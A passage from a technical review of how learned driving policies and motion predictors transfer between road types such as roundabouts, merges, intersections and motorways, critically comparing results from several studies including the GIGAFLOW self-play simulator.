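| Full system, one cooperating car | 24.1 | 17.4 | 2.3 |

With one cooperating car, the crash rate is ten times as high among aggressive drivers as among conservative ones. The full system's low crash rates depend on several cars sharing the same cooperative policy, so they are weak evidence of how a single automated car would fare in ordinary traffic.

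They also depend on a safety filter. When a learned policy selects an action for a car, the filter simulates it and substitutes another if the time to collision falls below a threshold. The filter stays on during testing, so it may account for part of the measured performance, as may the braking rule in the Delft hybrid.

To summarise transfer in one number, Valiente and colleagues define an adaptation error:

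error = ⅔ × crash percentage + ⅓ × percentage shortfall in distance

The shortfall compares the distance travelled with the maximum for that setting. A policy that never crashes but covers only 70% of the maximum distance has an error of 10, and so does one that covers the full distance but crashes in 15% of episodes. The first might be acceptable on a road, but the second's crash rate would rule it out. Valiente and colleagues also report crashes and distance separately, and the crash figures are the better guide to safety.

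Valiente and colleagues also tested fine-tuning. Some networks learned merging from scratch, while others first learned to exit or simply to drive along a motorway. The researchers repeated the experiment with exiting as the final task. The pre-trained networks learned faster than those trained from scratch but performed about as well in the end. Some of this speedup may come from having already learned basic motorway driving. The researchers don't report retesting the networks on their original task, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made them worse at it.

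### Entering a roundabout the policy has never seen

*From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi, 2020) covers a narrower decision, when to enter a roundabout. The policy's input is a simplified overhead view of the surrounding 50 by 50 metres, with separate images for the other vehicles, the planned path, the drivable area and the stop line. The car accelerates if the policy classifies the entry as clear, slows down if it is not clear, and approaches cautiously if it is uncertain.

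The researchers built synthetic copies of six real roundabouts in or around Parma, Italy. They trained the policy on four of them. During training they also ran it on a fifth, the validation roundabout, without letting it learn there, and kept the version of the network that did best on it. They used the sixth for the final test. Learned policies also controlled the surrounding cars, and these had trained on all six roundabouts so that they would behave sensibly on each.

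Capasso and colleagues compared five training setups, testing each for 3,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels. The table shows average results on the unseen sixth roundabout.

| Training | Success (%) | Crashes (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One roundabout | 90.7 | 9.3 | 103.5 |
| Five roundabouts | 89.1 | 10.9 | 100.5 |
| Five roundabouts, with noise | 97.9 | 2.1 | 116.4 |
| Four roundabouts, selected on a fifth | 95.2 | 4.8 | 108.2 |
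| Four roundabouts, selected on a fifth, with noise | 99.1 | 0.9 | 137.4 |

Training on five roundabouts instead of one did not improve performance on a new roundabout. The five-roundabout network succeeded in more than 98% of episodes on the roundabouts it was trained on but only 89.1% on the new one, slightly less than the network trained on one. Capasso and colleagues conclude that adding layouts does not by itself prevent overfitting.

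The comparison may understate the benefit of the extra layouts, because the two networks also differed in whether the ego vehicle's path varied during training. It varied for the single-roundabout network, which came from the group's previous work, but not for the five-roundabout network, and the lack of variation may have hurt performance.

Adding noise made the largest difference, reducing crashes from 10.9% to 2.1% with the same five roundabouts. The noise included errors in the position, size and heading of other vehicles, missed detections, and changes to the ego vehicle's path. As part of the noise, Capasso and colleagues also altered the shape of the entry lanes every 1,000 episodes, so the result doesn't show whether imperfect sensing or varied roads did more to improve transfer. Choosing the network by its performance on a separate roundabout also helped, even though this left one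 fewer roundabout for training.

Among the five networks, each more successful network drove more slowly, and the most successful took a third more steps than the network trained on a single roundabout. Crashes shorten the average by ending episodes early, but there were too few to explain the difference. The test had no time limit, so networks were not penalised for waiting. Some of the apparent generalisation may therefore be greater caution, which would reduce crashes on almost any road.

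### From the roundabout to a junction and real traffic

Capasso and colleagues tested one case of transfer from roundabouts to other roads. They placed two of their networks, without further training, at a junction where a side road joins a main road, and varied the angle between the roads. Yuan and colleagues later called transfer from roundabouts to other roads unexplored, in a 2023 paper.

The best network succeeded in 97.0% of episodes and crashed in the other 3.0%. The single-roundabout network succeeded in 91.9%, slightly more than on the unseen roundabout. This supports the view that entering a roundabout resembles turning into a main road from a side road.

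The junction had at most two, four or six other vehicles, compared with 10, 15 or 20 on the test roundabout, so it may have been an easier task. The best network still crashed about three times as often at the junction as on the roundabout. Capasso and colleagues didn't train a network at the junction, so a network trained there might also have reached 97%, or it might have reached 99.9%.

They also installed the best network in a self-driving car and tested it at a real roundabout in Parma. It entered city traffic more than 100 times, from three entry lanes, without errors. They could not run the same test with the single-roundabout network because errors in the car's sensing and localisation kept changing its output.

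Both networks had trained on a synthetic copy of the real roundabout, so the test shows transfer from simulation to reality on a known layout rather than transfer to a new road. Familiarity with the layout also can't explain why only one network worked. That network's training with noise is a more likely reason. A run of 100 entries without an error is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 3%. A policy that failed in 0.9% of entries, the best network's crash rate on the unseen roundabout, would complete 100 without an error about 40% of the time.

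### Which skills carried over

The table sorts the results by the skill that the policy needed on the new road.

| Skill | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a lane | Roundabout | Motorway and merge | 3.0 out of 3 on both |
| Following a car | Roundabout | Motorway | 3.0 out of 3 |
| Changing lanes | Roundabout | Motorway and merge | 1.0 and 1.5 out of 3 |
| Making room for another car | Merge or exit | The other of the two | Worked, but specialists did better |
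| Making room for another car | Conservative drivers | Aggressive drivers | The worst results in the study |
| Choosing when to enter | Roundabout | Side-road junction | 91.9% and 97.0% success |

The type of road does not predict these results well. Lane keeping still worked when a policy moved from a roundabout to a motorway, although the two look nothing alike, but making room failed on the same road when the drivers changed. Policies generally did well at tasks they had practised and could recognise from their inputs. On the roundabout, Yuan and colleagues' policy constantly practised following a lane but rarely practised leaving one.

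A different metric could reverse several of these conclusions. The policy in the study by Yuan and colleagues transferred perfectly on lane keeping but failed on lane changing. A strict time limit might have favoured the networks that Capasso and colleagues ranked lowest. For a merge, the most useful measure would be the percentage of attempts in which the car joins the traffic before the lane ends, without colliding or forcing another driver to brake hard, but none of the three groups measured this.

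These studies also did not include the most obvious reverse test, which is whether a car trained to join a motorway from a ramp can enter a roundabout. If a roundabout really is a series of merges, the car should need little or no further training. Valiente and colleagues trained on merges, but their learned cars were already on the motorway and only had to let another vehicle in.

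## Motion predictors trained on one road type and tested on another

Many driving systems use a motion predictor, a model that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A planner then uses the forecast to decide whether to go or yield. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a car in a roundabout will exit, a vehicle waiting to enter may pull out and cause a collision.

The braking rule in the Delft hybrid uses the simplest kind of predictor, which assumes constant speed and heading. Learned predictors instead learn from recordings of traffic. Researchers can test how well these predictors transfer between roads using recordings of real drivers, because the predictors don't control a vehicle.

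### Recordings of intersections, merges and roundabouts

Zhan and colleagues recorded the INTERACTION dataset with drones and traffic cameras at roundabouts, merges and intersections in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. They chose busy sites at rush hour, so at some of them drivers negotiate with each other every few seconds. Each site comes with a map of lane connections and traffic rules. The recordings include several near-collisions and one slight collision, in which a driver turning right from a stop sign hit a car that had priority. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the driver may have expected the other car, which was turning, to go straight.

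Two German datasets cover one interaction type each. The inD dataset contains 10 hours of recordings from four intersections without traffic lights, and rounD contains 6 hours from roundabouts (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021, *SCOUT*).

### Average and final displacement error

Researchers usually measure a forecast's error as the distance between a vehicle's predicted and actual positions. The average displacement error is the mean of that distance over all forecast time steps, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last time step.

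Suppose a car approaches a roundabout at 8 m/s and the model predicts it will keep that speed, but the driver brakes at 2 m/s² to yield. After one, two and three seconds, the car is 1, 4 and 9 metres short of its predicted position. The average error is (1 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 4.7 metres and the final error is 9 metres.

Averaging over many vehicles can hide a mistake about who will yield. If a model has an average error of 0.3 metres on 98 cars and makes this mistake on the other two, with an error of about 5 metres on each, its overall average is 0.39 metres. A model with an error of 0.4 metres on every car would score slightly worse, even though it never misjudged who would yield.

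Many models predict several possible paths, often six, and benchmarks score only the one closest to what happened. If a model predicts five paths that enter the roundabout and one that stops at the line, its error is low whether the driver enters or stops. But the planner has to choose an action before it is clear which path is right.

### Predicting which gap a car will take

*Scenario-Transferable Semantic Graph Reasoning for Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Prediction* (Hu, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2020) presents a model that predicts which gap in traffic a car will move into, and when and where. The model represents the scene as a graph whose nodes are gaps. The inputs for each gap include its length, the speed and acceleration of the vehicles at either end, and their distances from a reference point, such as a stop line or the place where two paths meet.

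The model measures these distances along the lane using Frenet coordinates, which give a vehicle's position as a distance along a path and a sideways offset from it. A car 20 metres before a merging point therefore has the same distance coordinate on a curved roundabout as on a straight road.

Hu and colleagues trained one model on data from an eight-arm roundabout in the INTERACTION dataset and tested it at a T-intersection without further training. They compared it with a model trained on data from that intersection.

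| Measured at the T-intersection | Trained at the roundabout | Trained at the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gap | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Error in the time of entry | 2.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Error in the position of the gap | 4.2 m | 2.7 m |
| Error in the car's position relative to the gap | 4.9 m | 1.4 m |

The transferred model was almost as good at predicting which gap a driver would choose, but clearly worse at predicting when and where the driver would enter it. A timing error of 2.1 seconds is large compared with the average critical gap of 4.7 seconds at a single-lane roundabout. But the test includes forecasts made several seconds before the car moved, when a planner would still have time to correct its decision.

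The model also received each car's true route, so it did not have to predict whether a car would turn or leave the roundabout. Both sites have the same speed limit, and Hu and colleagues expect transfer might work less well between places where people drive differently.

### From intersections to roundabouts and back

*Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for the harder task of forecasting a vehicle's path without knowing its route. From one second of movement, the model estimates where the vehicle could be three seconds later, as a set of overlapping probability distributions on the map, then fills in a path to each likely endpoint. The model is "variational", meaning it learns an approximate distribution over the quantities that define those endpoints instead of a single best value for each. The map helps determine where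 the endpoints lie, while the uncertainty around them depends only on how vehicles have been moving. Lu and colleagues separated the two to keep the model from tying its uncertainty to the roads in its training data.

Carrasco and colleagues tested a simpler model, called SCOUT, on inD and rounD. It takes the position, heading and type of each road user as input, links road users within 20 metres of each other, and uses no map. The table gives average and final displacement errors in metres for both models.

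| Model | Tested on | Trained on the same type | Trained on the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational model | Roundabouts | 0.44 / 1.08 | 0.61 / 1.56 |
| Variational model | Intersections | 0.56 / 1.41 | 0.56 / 1.39 |
| SCOUT | Roundabouts (rounD) | 1.22 / 2.55 | 1.38 / 3.45 |
| SCOUT | Intersections (inD) | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 1.02 |

Lu and colleagues report that the intersection-trained model's errors were only about 8% and 10% higher on roundabouts than at intersections, where they were 0.56 metres on average and 1.41 metres at the end of the forecast. The transfer gap is larger when measured against the model trained on roundabouts, because the intersection-trained model's errors there were 0.17 metres (39%) higher on average and 0.48 metres (44%) higher at the end of the forecast.

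In the other direction, the roundabout-trained model did about as well at intersections as the intersection specialist. A version trained on the full dataset had an error of 0.31 metres at intersections and 0.32 at roundabouts, so the small gap may partly reflect the specialist's own poor accuracy.

The version of SCOUT trained on roundabouts had an average error of 1.22 metres on roundabouts and 0.54 metres at intersections. Its error was lower at intersections because the roundabout recordings, from the rounD dataset, were harder to predict. The version trained on intersections was more accurate there, with an error of 0.33 metres. It was also more accurate than the roundabout-trained version on the smaller rounD roundabouts, where paths are straighter, but less accurate on the larger ones.

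In one example from Lu and colleagues, the roundabout was much smaller than most in the training data, and the model predicted only that the vehicle would take the nearest exit. Based on that forecast, the planner of a car waiting at the next entry could judge it safe to enter.

### New sites can matter as much as new road types

When a model trained at an intersection is tested at a roundabout, the location changes as well as the road type, so the lane positions and drivers are different too. *Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information* (Quintanar, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2021) reports tests that help to separate the two changes. The paper's basic model forecasts 4.8 seconds of a vehicle's movement from its own past positions, without a map or information about other traffic.

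The model trained on two rounD roundabouts and tested on the third had an average error of about 6.6 metres, whichever roundabout was held out. When trained on inD intersections and tested on rounD, it had an error of 5.9 metres. Training on other roundabouts therefore gave no advantage over training on intersections when the model was tested on a roundabout it had never seen. When the training and test data both included recordings from the same roundabouts, the error fell to 1.9 metres.

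Quintanar and colleagues describe the model's generalisation between road types as fairly adequate. It was about as good as generalisation to a new site of the same type, but neither was accurate enough for driving. When the model was trained on intersections (the inD dataset) and tested on roundabouts (rounD), its final position error was 15 metres, about half the width of a typical single-lane roundabout. In one example from another test, the model predicted a turn in the wrong direction.

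Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, trained a separate VectorNet model on data from each of six INTERACTION sites. VectorNet represents both lanes and past movements as short line segments. For four of the sites, the table shows the miss rate, which is the percentage of forecasts whose final position was too far from the real one. Bold figures are for models tested at their own training site.

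| Tested at | Chinese on-ramp | Chinese motorway | German roundabout | US roundabout | US intersection GL | US intersection MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese on-ramp | **5.9** | 72.1 | 84.3 | 55.2 | 78.5 | 91.3 |
| Chinese motorway | 37.0 | **9.6** | 56.5 | 28.2 | 78.6 | 33.7 |
| German roundabout | 73.3 | 89.0 | **45.5** | 42.8 | 39.9 | 57.2 |
| US roundabout | 64.7 | 72.0 | 36.7 | **20.7** | 62.2 | 34.2 |

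Interaction type predicts these results poorly. The model trained on the US roundabout transferred best to the on-ramp, ahead of the one trained on the Chinese motorway. At the German roundabout, models trained on the US roundabout and one US intersection beat the model trained on the German roundabout itself. That model had about 11,000 training examples, compared with roughly 100,000 and 128,000 for the other two, so having more data may have mattered more than training on a closer match to the test road.

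In the same experiment, 55% of the US roundabout model's forecasts on the on-ramp were misses, yet its average displacement error there was only 0.08 metres. Its average final error was 0.23 metres, which would be impossible if a miss meant an error of more than 2 metres, the threshold in the group's 2024 paper. The 2022 test must have used a much stricter threshold or a different distance scale, so comparisons between its sites are more informative than the absolute distances.

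*CILF* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal-learning method meant to make predictors rely on causes of movement that hold everywhere, such as physical laws and driving habits. During training, the method penalises features that would need a different decoder (the part of the network that produces the path) at each site. It is also meant to separate useful local information, such as traffic density, from noise.

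The "cross-scenario" test used predictors trained on one roundabout, one merge and one intersection together, and tested them on eight other sites. The training data therefore included all three road types, and only the locations were new. With an older predictor called S-LSTM, the average error was 1.2 metres at the training sites and 2.2 metres at the new ones. The causal method reduced the error at the new sites to 2.1 metres. Across the three predictors tested, it reduced average error at new sites by between 3.7% and 5.5%, which is small compared with the increase caused by the change of site.

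### What successful predictors have in common

The models from Hu and colleagues (2020) and Lu and colleagues (2024) both had information about the shape of the road ahead, and neither depended on the site's global position. Hu and colleagues measured position along the lane, while Lu and colleagues' variational model converted global coordinates into a local frame. These inputs may explain why both models transferred well, and may also explain the good transfer of the lane-keeping policy that Yuan and colleagues moved from a roundabout to a motorway.

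The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because none of these comparisons changed the coordinate system while keeping the model and data the same. VectorNet transferred badly even though it had a map, while SCOUT transferred moderately well without one, though over a forecast of only 3.2 seconds. Carrasco and colleagues found that SCOUT formed links to parked cars and suggest that it treated them as the edge of the road, so other vehicles may have provided some of the information missing without a map.

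Zhou, Yuan and Han (2026) built *CARLA-Round*, a simulated roundabout dataset with systematically varied conditions, because real recordings are scarce and mix many factors together. Traffic density had the strongest effect on prediction difficulty. The dataset covers only roundabouts, but a similar design that also varied the interaction type could separate the effect of road shape from that of traffic.

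### Whether better predictions lead to better driving

Every cross-type result above comes from an open-loop test, in which the recorded vehicles can't react to a planner that uses the forecasts. Suppose a recorded driver waited on a ramp while a motorway car passed at a steady speed. A model that predicted the motorway car would slow down gets a high error. But if a planner had merged on the basis of that forecast, the motorway driver might have braked, making the forecast correct.

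Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this difference the dynamics gap. They tested ten predictors, from a constant-speed rule to large neural networks, with two planners in a simulator with reactive traffic. One planner treated each forecast as certain, while the other allowed for uncertainty and for other drivers' reactions. They measured safety, speed and comfort. Because collisions were rare with the second planner, they measured safety as the share of time spent within 1 metre of another road user.

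Displacement error on fixed recordings did not correlate strongly with driving performance, but the correlation was strong when Tran and colleagues measured the error while each predictor was guiding the vehicle. Predictors therefore need to be accurate in the situations that the vehicle's own decisions create. Computing time also matters, since an accurate but slow model can leave the planner too little time to act. The simulated drivers only approximate real ones, so the dynamics gap could be larger or smaller on a real road.

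Researchers in 2026 still treat displacement error as an incomplete measure. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates alongside it at every half-second up to six seconds, to show when a model trained only on recordings starts to drift. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* tested a method that changed the ego vehicle's planned path by only centimetres relative to the human driver's. Closed-loop scores rose by 16.5 points for one driving model and 9.5 for another, even though the second model's plans moved slightly further from the human path. The method changed plans for the ego vehicle rather than forecasts of other drivers, but displacement error measures both in the same way. None of the cross-type experiments connected its transferred predictor to a planner, so they can't show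 how many more collisions a 0.17-metre transfer gap would cause.

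## Training one policy on many road types

Training one policy on intersections, merges and roundabouts together can avoid much of the transfer problem. It also avoids catastrophic forgetting, but the policy needs enough practice on every type of road, which requires a very fast simulator.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called GIGAFLOW at Apple and trained one driving policy in it. They then tested the policy, unchanged, on three driving benchmarks from other groups. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, they report that it beat the best earlier result on each.

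### Self-play

In self-play, a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself, a method that first became known for board games. In GIGAFLOW, a single network drives every car, lorry and bicycle and also moves the pedestrians. Training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator places between one and 150 road users at random on a map and gives each a random destination, often with waypoints on the way.
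2. Every 0.3 seconds, the network chooses one of 12 actions for each road user. An action combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration, so the policy steers as well as controlling speed.
3. Each road user receives its own reward for reaching its goals, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and driving roughly.
4. PPO updates the network from the experience of all of them.

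Encounters at merges and roundabouts are unscripted and arise when road users with different destinations meet at junctions in the maps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw the vehicles take turns at zipper merges and coordinate at busy roundabouts and intersections without signals.

GIGAFLOW's full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the paper's estimate of about $5 per million kilometres, the computing cost roughly $8,000. The run contained a trillion state transitions, 250,000 times the Delft hybrid's four million training steps, although GIGAFLOW's total counts transitions for every road user.

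Most of that driving is uneventful, so the training algorithm discards the roughly 80% of samples in which the action turned out almost exactly as well as expected. This more than doubled the training speed. In a shorter comparison run without the filter, the policy ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

The policy needed a lot of training to merge reliably. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After a billion transitions, only vehicles on the right got past it. After ten billion, vehicles in the left lane sometimes succeeded, and after 100 billion (about 90 million kilometres) every vehicle did so reliably. In another test, three streams of traffic joined without signals, and the policy learned the right turn well before the left turn and the U-turn. Some failures in smaller experiments may therefore come from too little training, though the merges in those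 experiments were also easier than these.

### Randomising roads, vehicles and drivers

Domain randomisation means changing the properties of a simulator at random during training, so that a policy can't depend on any one value. Researchers hope that the properties of a real road will fall within the range used in training. Capasso and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding noise to their roundabouts, while GIGAFLOW randomises far more.

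| Property | Range during training |
|---|---|
| Roads | Eight maps from CARLA with 136 km of road, stretched, skewed and mirrored into 128 versions |
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m |
| Response to throttle and steering | 80% to 125% of normal |
| Top speed | 13 to 30 m/s |
| Collision penalty | 0 to 3 points, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Traffic lights | Random timings, and no working lights at all in 20% of episodes |
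| Erratic road users | Up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason |

The network receives the settings of the vehicle it is driving but not those of other vehicles. It can therefore drive a long lorry differently from a small car, but it can't distinguish a careful driver ahead from a reckless one. Valiente and colleagues found that policies trained among conservative drivers did worst among aggressive ones, a problem this design addresses. An engineer can choose a cautious style by changing the settings, without retraining the network.

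The inputs also suit unfamiliar roads. They include the vehicle's distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane, the curvature of the road and other vehicles' positions relative to its own. Yuan and colleagues' roundabout policy had similar lane inputs, and it kept its lane on a motorway.

### Scores on benchmarks from other groups

Two of the three benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, start from a recorded scene of real traffic and simulate the next 8 to 14 seconds. Waymax uses Waymo's recordings. The other cars follow versions of the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard car-following formula. The CARLA benchmarks use routes of one to three kilometres with scripted hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road.

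The table compares the GIGAFLOW policy with the best other system in the paper's comparison. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW policy | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (Val14 scenarios) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA, public test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one from progress, collisions and leaving the road.

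Every transfer gap here is negative if the other systems count as the specialists. On nuPlan, the gap is 92.2 − 93.8 = −1.6 points. But these systems used other methods and much less simulated driving, and engineers designed some of them by hand, so the gap reflects those differences as well as the benefit of broad training.

A higher total score doesn't always mean fewer crashes. On CARLA's public test routes, the GIGAFLOW policy scored higher than the rule-based expert in second place but hit other vehicles about as often (a rate of 0.07 compared with 0.06). It ran fewer red lights and never got stuck.

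The policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had collisions in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. They reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy had caused, and could have avoided, only five. They attributed 104 to simulated drivers who, for example, swerved into the ego vehicle, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They were judging their own policy, although they published the videos.

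The paper's best-known figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from GIGAFLOW itself, not from any of these benchmarks. All the other vehicles in that simulation followed the same policy, set to drive cautiously.

### New maps and traffic, but familiar road types

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call these tests zero-shot because the policy never trained on the benchmarks. A test can meet that condition without including any new type of interaction. The nuPlan and Waymo scenes include merges and unprotected turns, and the policy had practised both. Some nuPlan scenes come from places that drive on the left, but mirroring a training map also puts traffic on the left. The CARLA tests may not have used new roads, since all eight training maps came from CARLA.

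The tests still differed considerably from training. The policy had trained only on artificial maps, among copies of itself, but it coped with the geometry of real streets, errors in recorded sensor data and traffic that followed different rules. This is much stronger evidence of transfer between maps and styles of traffic than the smaller experiments offer.

The evidence is weaker for motorway merging. A nuPlan or Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres of driving, which is too short for the 125-metre merge into 30 m/s traffic calculated earlier. In training, only vehicles with the highest speed setting could reach 30 m/s.

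The paper's results tables separate kinds of error, such as collisions and red-light violations, but not kinds of road. A policy could be poor at roundabouts and still score well if roundabouts are rare in the test. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark from 2024, partly addresses this by scoring merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs separately. However, its training recordings cover the same kinds of scenario as its test routes, so a good merging score shows that a model learned to merge from examples of merging, but not that it can transfer what it learned from other kinds of scenario.

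### Later self-play systems

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied the same ideas to a single map of Tartu, the Estonian city where its researchers hope to deploy a policy. Its policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's on CARLA and Waymax. In purpose-built scenarios, they crossed intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they ignored stop signs, relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, and collected the reward at traffic-light stop lines without behaving as the designers intended.

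Self-play naturally risks teaching a policy to rely on other drivers' cooperation. If every other driver is a copy of the policy and has learned to avoid collisions, pulling out in front of one often works. GIGAFLOW's inattentive drivers and low collision penalties make this work less often during training.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured the effect of adding maps. The table gives its results in IDM traffic for policies that used no human data. The highest possible score is presumably 1.

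| Training maps | Score | At-fault collisions (%) | All collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 maps. Between 10,000 and 50,000 maps, the change in at-fault collisions was within the margin of error. Capasso and colleagues saw no benefit from training on five roundabouts instead of one. Judging by these figures, four extra layouts may have been too few.

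Eight maps were enough for GIGAFLOW, but each has between 4 and 40 kilometres of lanes, and the maps in a collection of 50,000 are probably much smaller. The map counts also don't show how many roundabouts or merges each collection contained, so the gains could come from new kinds of road or from more examples of the same kinds.

A small amount of human driving data helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, 30 minutes of demonstrations cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Adding 900 maps helped far more than either amount of demonstrations.

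Human data may matter more for how a policy interacts with human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with them. It therefore uses a separate large model to reward human-like behaviour. GIGAFLOW's policy might also benefit from such a reward. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated road users resemble real ones, it scored 0.62, while the best model trained on recordings scored 0.66 and the recorded humans themselves scored 0.72. The test gives fairly high scores even to unrealistic behaviour, though, since road users that never moved scored 0.50.

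### Retraining for each road

Other recent papers base their claims of generality on several separately trained policies. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to write the reward function and choose the order of training tasks. The policy trains with that reward function and task order, and passes its decisions to an MPC. To move from overtaking to merging or to an intersection, the researchers changed only the text description of the task and trained again.

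In dense traffic the resulting policies succeeded in 94% of merges, 90% of left turns, 91% of straight crossings and 99% of right turns. These are good results for an automated training procedure, which also saves engineers the work of designing a reward for each road.

It isn't clear how much the vision-language model contributed to the results for merging and intersections. In the overtaking task, ordinary PPO with an expert-written reward succeeded in 62% of dense-traffic trials, compared with 93% for the full system. The merging and intersection tests didn't include this baseline, so ordinary PPO might have done nearly as well in them.

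Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026) propose a network called DecisionPerceiver in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving*. It compresses information about any number of nearby vehicles into a fixed number of learned summaries, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic. They trained it separately on a motorway, an intersection and a roundabout in Highway-Env, with a different reward for each, and claim that it generalises across driving tasks.

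The table shows the percentage of test episodes that ended early, which Contreras and colleagues use as a measure of safety. The other three networks are existing designs that they trained in the same way.

| Network | Motorway | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSet | 8.8 | 32.6 | 5.4 |
| LFFDS | 18.0 | 33.2 | 5.2 |
| Ego-attention | 0.0 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| DecisionPerceiver | 0.0 | 43.2 | 0.0 |

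DecisionPerceiver had the worst result of the four at the intersection, where it also drove fastest. The paper's conclusion claims that its collision rate was five to eight times lower than the strongest baseline's in two of the three scenarios. This is true only against the weaker baselines, because Ego-attention also had no collisions on the motorway or the roundabout.

Retraining for each map can also hide a weakness in transfer. DecisionPerceiver's inputs include the ego vehicle's position in map coordinates, an input that may also have caused pure PPO's failure on the Delft on-ramp. The coordinates do no harm when each map has its own network, but a single network used across maps might depend on them, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

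The separate results have one advantage over GIGAFLOW's combined scores: they show on which road the method performs poorly. DecisionPerceiver's average over the three roads would be 14.4%, which doesn't reflect its performance on any one of them.

### A roundabout from five demonstrations

*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) tested an approach between zero-shot transfer and retraining. It trained a model on four Highway-Env scenarios (motorway driving, a motorway exit, a merge and an intersection). The model then learned a held-out roundabout scenario from five demonstrations.

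The model is a diffusion model. During training, the researchers add random noise to recorded drives and the network learns to remove it. Once trained, it can turn pure noise into a new drive. The result also depends on the starting situation s₀ and a concept c, which is a list of numbers that represents a text description of the task.

For the roundabout, the researchers froze the network G and searched for the concept that made the five demonstrated drives τ most probable:

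c* = argmax Σ log G(τ | c, s₀)

The search changes only the concept, so the network can't lose what it learned from the four earlier roads. In practice, the researchers searched for two concepts at once, with a weight for each, which lets the model blend behaviours it has already learned. A planner then turned the generated drives into actions in the simulator.

The model succeeded from 12 of 50 new starting situations (24%) with two concepts and from 7 (14%) with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are far too low for practical use. The other methods in the comparison also did poorly. One often completed the roundabout but also crashed often, while another rarely crashed but never finished, usually getting no further than the middle.

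The training scenarios may explain part of the difficulty. In the merge, the ego vehicle was already on the motorway and had to let another car in. At the intersection, it turned left across traffic. Neither scenario trained the policy to join circulating traffic and leave at the second exit. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a policy trained to join traffic would handle roundabouts well.

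The experiment also included no model trained on roundabouts from the start, so the transfer gap is unknown. Unlike the GIGAFLOW benchmarks, it held out a whole interaction type while keeping the same simulator. But its four training scenarios offer far less variety than GIGAFLOW does, and the low score may reflect that more than how well a broadly trained policy would transfer.

### Choosing the training distribution

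Broad training removes several known causes of failure. Training with varied traffic speeds keeps a policy from choosing gaps by distance alone, and training with varied drivers keeps it from depending on other drivers to yield. A single policy also doesn't need a separate system to recognise each road type and switch networks at the right moment.

Designers have to decide what the training should contain, and they can't check every consequence in advance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited GIGAFLOW's red lights to ten seconds because a policy that discounts later rewards might otherwise learn to run a red light to reach its goal sooner. In the benchmarks, the policy also waited at lights much longer than those in its training, as they wanted. The Tartu policies also trained by self-play, but they drove through stop signs.

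Holding out a road type would show how much a broadly trained policy depends on having seen every type in training. Researchers could train one policy on maps without roundabouts and another on the full set, using the same method, inputs and budget, then test both on roundabouts. The difference between their scores would be the transfer gap.

If the policy performed almost as well on new road types as on those it trained on, that would suggest it had learned to judge priority and gaps in traffic in a general way. It might then cope with a layout missing from its training, such as a diverging diamond interchange, where traffic briefly crosses to the opposite side of the road. A large drop in performance would mean that training has to cover nearly every road type before the vehicle goes anywhere new.

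The shorter comparison runs by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues took 660 GPU-hours each, compared with 1,900 for the full run. Three runs of that shorter length, one without intersections, one without on-ramps and one without roundabouts, would therefore take about as much computing as training the original policy once. Roundabouts would be the cleanest type to remove, whereas a policy that never saw an on-ramp would still practise merging at every roundabout entry and every right turn.

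## What a simulated collision rate measures

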